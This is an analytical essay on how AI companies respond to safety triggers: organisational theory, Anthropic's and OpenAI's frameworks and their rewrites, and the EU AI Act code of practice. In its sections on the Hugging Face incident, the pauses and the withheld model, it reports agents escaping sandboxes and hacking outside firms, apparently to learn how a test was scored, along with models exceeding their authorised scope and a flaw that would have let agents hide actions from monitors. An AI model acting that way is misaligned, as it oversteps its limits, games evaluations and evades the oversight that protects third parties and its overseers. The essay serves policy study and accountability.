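At an AI lab racing a competitor, decoupling would mean that executives publish a safety framework, choose a launch date for commercial reasons and fit the tests into the time left. Frameworks would look alike across the industry, but the amount of testing behind them would vary widely. The best evidence would be internal records of how often test results had changed a launch date. If none of 20 evaluations had done so, an auditor should be suspicious, although all 20 models might have been safe.

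Meyer and Rowan's theory also implies that companies will accept paperwork more readily than inspection. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts plan for frequent independent reviews, but both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit, which checks whether a company follows its own framework. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September 2026 to expand outside evaluators' access. Inspection may itself become a ceremony, which would fit the theory, but if both refusing and welcoming inspectors count as support, the theory predicts very little.

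The American state laws make decoupling riskier, because an attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that ignores its own framework. A company could respond by changing its practices to match the framework, or by rewriting the framework to require only what it already does.

### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that threatened organisations become less flexible, using less information, moving control towards the top and falling back on the responses they know best. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the idea to a company cutting staff, defined a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm the organisation's vital interests.

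The effect on a laboratory would depend on what its leaders found threatening. If they feared a competitor's launch, they might consult fewer people and rush out their own model, because they have practice at releasing products quickly. If they feared a pending regulatory trigger, they might repeat an old lobbying campaign without considering a compulsory investigation, which would harm them less than a delay. In either case, objections from safety staff would be less likely to reach the person deciding.

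A dispute at OpenAI might illustrate this. Around the start of October 2026, after a summer in which its agents had hacked several companies, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, they wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that people could now seemingly be dismissed for conduct considered normal a month earlier. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. If the researchers are right, OpenAI restricted the flow of information under pressure, much as the theory predicts.

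CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI told staff and the public that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI had also let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. This widened the flow of information, whereas threat rigidity predicts that it would narrow.

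The research behind the theory doesn't settle such cases. Staw and colleagues based their argument on earlier studies, not new data. More than forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review by DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), still called for research on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

### Different departments, different rules

When a company loses discretion to a trigger, particular people in the company lose the power to decide. If a failed test automatically stops a launch, the executive who used to approve launches loses power to the team that runs the tests.

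In the worked case, a product manager whose bonus depends on launches would favour discretion, because with it the firm releases 85 percent of the models that fail the test. A safety researcher who counted everyone's losses would prefer the binding delay, at least until investigations improved. A company lawyer might like a fixed rule because following it gives the company a defence in court, or might dislike it because a failed test gives plaintiffs evidence. These preferences are guesses based on people's jobs, since product managers and lawyers seldom publish their views on triggers.

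Researchers have been more outspoken. In July 2026 about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Korbak and colleagues' own letter asks for "well-defined internal procedures" and for freedom to work with outside experts, so they wanted clear rules for some decisions and more discretion for researchers in others. Signatories are not a random sample of staff, and they may support regulation in general without supporting any particular threshold.

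Staff can sometimes influence executives. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe OpenAI's politics. According to Reuters, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had withdrawn a pledge of another $25 million to Leading the Future. Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

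Research on other industries suggests that a company's response to outside pressure depends partly on which departments hold power. Delmas and Toffel (2008) studied nearly 500 industrial facilities and found that outside groups had more effect on a facility's managers when those groups dealt with an influential corporate department. As a result, facilities under similar pressure adopted different environmental practices. By analogy, a regulator that dealt only with an AI laboratory's policy staff might have little effect on launches if the product team controlled them.

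*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI governance inside companies, notes that employees may have considerable power to reshape an organisation even where nobody is accountable for turning its principles into results. That power is fragile if it depends on one person's willingness to object. A binding trigger would give such objections legal force, which may be why some safety staff want rules that their employers oppose.

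### How these accounts differ from the psychological one

The organisational theories explain resistance without assuming, as reactance theory does, that an option seems more valuable when it is threatened, and they make different predictions in some situations.

| Account | If the trigger removes an option the company would never use | After the trigger takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Option value | No opposition | The company complies if breaking the rule would cost more |
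| Reactance, then rationalisation | Opposition while the rule might still fail | Attitudes towards the rule improve |
| Decoupling | Little opposition if complying is mostly paperwork | The written policy changes and daily work does not |
| Threat rigidity | Little response unless leaders see a threat to vital interests | Control stays at the top while the threat lasts |

A competitor's launch could also cause threat rigidity, but it should not cause reactance because it restricts nobody's freedom. Decoupling and rationalisation both lead companies to object less after a law passes, but only rationalisation, in which executives sincerely come to accept the rule, would leave them no reason to keep inspectors away.

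In the psychological experiments, people resisted a restriction more when it might still fail. Oliver, by contrast, expected uncertainty to reduce resistance, because organisations unsure of the future copy one another and give up the illusion of control. She meant uncertainty about the world in general, so the two claims are compatible. A laboratory might fight a bill because the bill could still be defeated, and also copy its competitors' safety policies because it is unsure what the next models will do.

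Public opposition to a pending bill is the most visible behaviour, but it is consistent with all of the theories. A company might fight a bill because it would cost the company money, because its executives resent it, or because the company has always lobbied. Schneiberg and Clemens describe a similar problem in research on institutions, where explanations based on self-interest and on social norms can fit the same evidence. The causes may also be mixed. George and colleagues (2006) argued that an organisation's response depends partly on how its key decision makers interpret the pressure, so an executive's resentment could affect the estimates behind a decision that appears purely calculated.

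Researchers who privately asked staff what a delay would cost could distinguish the theories better by comparing departments within one company. While a bill was pending, reactance would raise estimates mainly among the people who approve launches, because the bill threatens their freedom to decide. The testing team's estimates would stay about the same.

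## What happens to companies' own triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers have also written triggers for themselves, in safety frameworks that promise stronger safeguards, and sometimes a halt, when models reach certain capability levels. Anthropic had hoped its framework would compel its growing organisation to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model (Anthropic, 2026). By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models at or near some of those levels, so there is now some evidence of what happens to such promises.

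### What makes a promise binding

Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because a bank will lend only to a borrower it can take to court. A company's promise is binding when the company would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. Otherwise, others can learn from the promise only what the company expects to want later.

The philosopher Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses as an example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. This worked because other people controlled the ropes, whereas a company that can rewrite its own safety framework controls its own restraints.

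Rewriting gives a company a second way out of a promise, and it will take the cheaper one. Suppose a company has promised to delay a model until its safeguards are ready. It keeps the promise as long as

d × v < min(B, R)

where d is the length of the delay in weeks, v is the loss per week, B is the cost of breaking the promise and R is the cost of rewriting it first. Say that breaking it would cost $1 billion in fines, lost customers and resignations, rewriting it would cost $300 million in lost trust, and each week of delay costs $100 million. The company accepts a two-week delay, which costs $200 million. Faced with a ten-week delay, it rewrites the promise. Raising the fine to $5 billion would make no difference, because rewriting would still cost $300 million. But if rivals paused too and the weekly loss fell to $10 million, the company would accept a delay of almost 30 weeks.

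The formal obstacles to rewriting a company's own triggers are low. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Most of R therefore depends on how staff, customers and governments react.

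### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI and fourteen other companies made a similar promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would set its own thresholds for when a severe risk became intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

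The version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) and the policy's changelog list several early changes that gave the company more flexibility.

| Date | Earlier rule | New rule | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models at least every three months | Every six months | The short interval led to rushed tests; the latest had finished three days late |
| October 2024 | Stronger safeguards apply automatically at a set level of autonomy | Reaching that level prompts more evaluation | Models at that level would not need the stronger safeguards |
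| October 2024 | Use tests specified in advance | Make a case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict |
| May 2025 | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | A minor revision |

The October 2024 version also added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, so the changes were not all in one direction. The May 2025 change is more suspicious because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

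The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the general pledge to pause. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the next threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

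Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and no competitor is close. This promise lasts only until the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until it matched their precautions.

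Neither promise applies if even one rival is both close behind and careless. Suppose there are four rivals and each independently has a 25 percent chance of being both. The chance that at least one is would be

1 − (1 − 0.25)^4 ≈ 68 percent.

The 25 percent figure is invented, but the promises are likely to lapse when many companies are competing. They also require strong evidence about competitors' secret work, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

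Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, it said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so thresholds had not led to the joint action it had hoped for. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

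The last reason is competition. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

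The argument is reasonable for a long pause by one company whose rivals have equally capable models. But every leading developer can make it, and if they all do, none will pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change written in a personal capacity, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to people who thought the pledge was absolute. But the old policy required Anthropic to justify an exception to pausing, whereas the new one lets it continue unless one of two unusual situations applies. The new rule is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for competition.

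Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Changing the pledge openly was more honest. The change also added requirements that the company publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and that its board and the trust explicitly approve any report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by July 8. One of them, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

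### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. A model still rated critical after safeguards could not be "developed further". A review titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* summed up the critical level as "do not train further".

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* took effect in April 2025. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Since OpenAI writes the standard, it can also decide when the halt ends.

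The new version contained an exception for competition. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it required. It would first have to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

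OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much its own safeguards can help. That makes sense if criminals can get the same capability elsewhere. The duty to announce an adjustment is a useful check, but being more protective than a rival is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical review, concluded more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misbehaving models inside the company, but noted that the sections on safeguards do not say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

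One definition became stricter on the company, because a model can meet the 2025 version well before it meets the 2023 version. In 2023, a model could reach the critical level for hacking by attacking unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025, doing so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" was enough.

### The Hugging Face incident and the first pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

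OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold.

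The incident caused the first of these steps, and concern about an upcoming model contributed to the later ones. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its framework, but did not say that any threshold in the framework had required it to stop. It had also monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records through an expanded system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

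A new trigger in the expanded system pages staff when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, whereas a manager with ordinary discretion could let the work continue during a dispute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

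Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, during tests in which staff had accidentally left them connected to the internet. On August 14 the company nevertheless said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These steps appear to have been a response to the incidents, but they were much narrower than a halt to developing its most capable models, so the two statements are compatible.

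### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company acting on a preset threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

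On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

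Applying the threshold still required judgement, because it refers to "many" hardened systems and no score can be used to determine how many that is. But OpenAI had written the definition sixteen months earlier, which made the evidence harder to ignore. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the launch of a separate product, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5, so access may have widened since.

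It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards of a Critical standard. OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its new security requirements and restarted its largest training run on August 28. The company kept its promise if those requirements count as the Critical standard, but probably broke it if the standard had to appear in the framework first. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18 the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September statement applied the old definition and did not mention a new version.

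### The September pause and the withheld model

On September 20, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The system worked much as intended, but OpenAI ordered the wider pause in response to the incident.

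During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in outside software and errors in OpenAI's own settings, which the company fixed. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

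OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The 2025 framework sets no pass mark for staying within scope, so OpenAI seems to have made a judgement about the test results. But the framework does require safeguards against misaligned models in some circumstances, so it may have influenced the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, now lists alignment tests among the company's precautions for using a model internally.

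A company could base a numerical rule for this behaviour on the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted these systems in 56 percent of trials, while the original Astra never did. A company could promise to withhold any model that targeted them in more than, say, 1 percent of trials, but it would still have to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested.

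### Why some promises held

The promises that companies kept placed a limited burden on them. Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards in May 2025 without being certain that its model needed them, and later described the burden as reasonable. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model, and it kept that promise. OpenAI could prepare Astra's safeguards in weeks. Anthropic's old pledge, by contrast, could have required a pause with no foreseeable end, because one company might have been unable to build some of the safeguards alone.

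Rivals' conduct explains part of the difference, because a long pause hurts a company far more when its competitors keep going. But Anthropic did not list competition among its reasons for the longer testing interval, and it called the narrower security standard a minor revision. OpenAI paused some of its work in August even though its main rival maintained that it had no need to do the same. OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals in its August and September statements about Astra.

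OpenAI's pauses therefore count against the broad claim that no company can slow down alone, but they are weak evidence about longer delays. The company stopped some kinds of work for two weeks and others for 11 days, and even its largest training run was on hold only until late August. A company that accepts a delay this short might still abandon a promise that required a six-month one.

Incidents led to more of the year's pauses than preset thresholds did, although an incident, like a bank's falling capital ratio, is a late warning. An incident makes it harder to carry on because customers, officials and staff are watching. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity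 by its agents.

The record covers only a few decisions at two companies, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of firms "checking their own homework", given how that has worked in other industries. A company has much more reason to publicise a pause than to mention that it decided a model had not crossed a threshold.

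State laws have begun to expose companies to fines for breaking their own safety frameworks. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A violation could have led to millions of dollars in fines.

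The law does much less to deter companies from rewriting their frameworks. California lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework in May, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". This separation makes it easier to see what the law requires, but may leave the more ambitious promises in documents that no attorney general can enforce.

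## The European code of practice and the companies that refused it

The European Union also relies on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, but it ties them to a statute. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that refuse must show compliance some other way. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the Act had been law for eleven months, so companies could no longer block its passage.

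### From a training run to a legal duty

| Articles | What they provide |
|---|---|
| 51(1) and 51(2) | A model with high-impact capabilities poses systemic risk, and training above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that it has them |
| 52(1) | The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks |
| 52(2) and 52(3) | The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument |
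| 52(4) and 52(5) | The Commission can designate other models, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months |
| 51(3) and 97 | The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months |
| 53 | Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data |
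| 55 | Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft |
| 91 to 93 and 101 | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and fine developers |

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The run would pass the threshold a third of the way through, but the two-week notification period starts as soon as the developer knows the model will cross it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the duty to notify applies even in the planning phase, because companies allocate computing power before a large run begins.

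According to Technology's Legal Edge, a developer that contests the presumption must rely on what the model can do. Arguing that compute is a poor measure of danger in general would not help. This is awkward for a developer that notifies early, because it has no finished model to test and can offer only a forecast.

When the Commission considers designating a model below the threshold, it can also weigh the model's reach under Annex XIII of the Act. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

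### The dispute over the number

The third paragraph of *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission decides when that is, so it has considerable discretion. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the systemic-risk class as the most advanced models at a given time, or those with an equivalent impact, and notes that a handful of companies made such models at the time.

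Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany asked for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. By April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass 10^25, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

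Raising the threshold to the American level of 10^26 would spare other developers as well as a few European start-ups. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models used less compute than that, so they would no longer fall under the presumption. The Commission could still designate them, but it would have to make a case for each model, whereas now the developer has to argue for an exception.

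This is close to the arrangement in which lawmakers fix a duty and leave only the threshold adjustable. The two governments lobbied over the threshold, which the Commission can change without asking Parliament to reopen the Act. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plans to simplify digital law.

### What a signature is worth

Independent experts drafted the code in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern every developer of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55, so it concerns only developers of systemic-risk models.

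The safety chapter contains an evaluation trigger like those in company frameworks. Signatories define risk levels by what a model can do, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and use these criteria to determine whether to go ahead with developing or releasing the model. They write their own criteria, which the Commission's AI Office can question. The chapter also requires each company to name the people responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking its risks.

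The European Commission promises companies that sign the code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) adds that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. The law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act*, expects stricter checks on companies that refuse to sign.

A company could reasonably refuse to sign the code. The maximum fine under the Act is 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €100 billion in revenue could owe €3 billion. If refusing raised its chance of that fine by one percentage point, the refusal would cost it €30 million on average. The company would save money by refusing if the code's extra measures cost more than that. Refusing also carried little risk at first, because the Commission could not fine developers of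 general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began.

### Who signed

By August 1, 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. All seven were still listed in September 2026, when the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* showed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were not on the list.

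OpenAI described the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules while expanding in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. On July 31, 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company had set out how its practices matched the code.

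Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that it would throttle the development and use of AI models in Europe (TipRanks, *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*).

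Kaplan did not identify the measures he meant, so his complaint about scope is hard to assess. His complaint about uncertainty has better support. More than a year later, the Commission's own department for digital policy published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of just one of the code's commitments, the one on who is responsible for risk. The study uses the ordinary meaning of the text, related law and the purpose of the rules to work out what developers should do first. But refusing the code does not remove this uncertainty, since a company outside it has to interpret the Act's shorter and vaguer articles alone.

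Meta remains subject to those articles. Its Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, though PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) explains that models on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Newer models get no grace period.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which depends on the compute threshold, and rejected the transparency and copyright chapters, which also apply to smaller models. The Commission requires it to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. When it signed, xAI called the copyright part an overreach, and it later sued California over a law on disclosing training data. Its partial refusal is evidence of resistance to disclosure and copyright rules, but hardly of resistance to compute triggers.

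Meta softened its position in one respect in July 2026, when it agreed to sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Writing for Meta in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) says that the company has worked on labelling since February 2024 and warns against further regulatory complexity. Meta was agreeing to something it largely did already, so we can infer little from this about whether it would now accept the code it refused.

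### The campaign to stop the clock

In early July 2025, weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began, European companies asked the Commission to delay the Act. Kaplan cited their "Stop the Clock" letter in his statement and said 44 of Europe's largest businesses had signed it, including Airbus and BNP Paribas. The Decoder reported that Mistral was among the companies that wanted a two-year delay and that the Commission declined.

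The companies had some reason to complain about timing. Article 56 of the Act required the code to be ready by May 2, 2025, but it came out ten weeks late, on July 10. That left developers just over three weeks to study it before August 2, though Mistral still signed.

The campaigners later got part of what they wanted. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by sixteen months to December 2027. It also postponed rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys by a year, to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow national authorities, so the companies' letter may have mattered less than the lack of preparation. The amendments left the duties for general-purpose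 models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, had found the Commission very cooperative until then. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models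 received additional questions under Article 55.

After the summer's security incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

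In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received their replies on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests and said that officials were assessing the replies. Both companies signed the code in full, so signing has not protected them from scrutiny.

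The central legal question is whether the Act applies to a model during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use. Some lawyers conclude that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Act would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

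The official's reading is sensible policy, since the exemption best suits work that stays in the laboratory. Its legal basis is weaker, because the exemption in Article 2 depends on whether a model has reached the market and does not mention escape. The Commission would have a stronger case if the agents ran on a model that the company already sold in Europe.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports complaints that the Commission's enforcement was too slow and had too few resources. President Trump, by contrast, has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

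### What the companies opposed once the law had passed

The experiments on certain and uncertain restrictions suggest that opposition should fade once people are sure a rule will take effect. In Europe, it mostly shifted to different targets. The campaign for delay concerned the dates, France and Germany objected to the numerical threshold, xAI accepted only some of the code's chapters, and lawyers now argue about testing. Even Kaplan used the Act as his standard when he objected that the code went beyond it.

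Once repeal was unlikely, companies could gain more by asking for a later date or a narrower reading, which would explain this pattern even if none of them had come to like the law. Mistral's behaviour fits this explanation well, since it asked for a delay, failed to get one and then signed. No one compared the companies' private views before and after the Act passed, so there is no evidence that they grew more favourable. The law was still not wholly certain, and the Omnibus proved the campaigners right that some of its dates could move.

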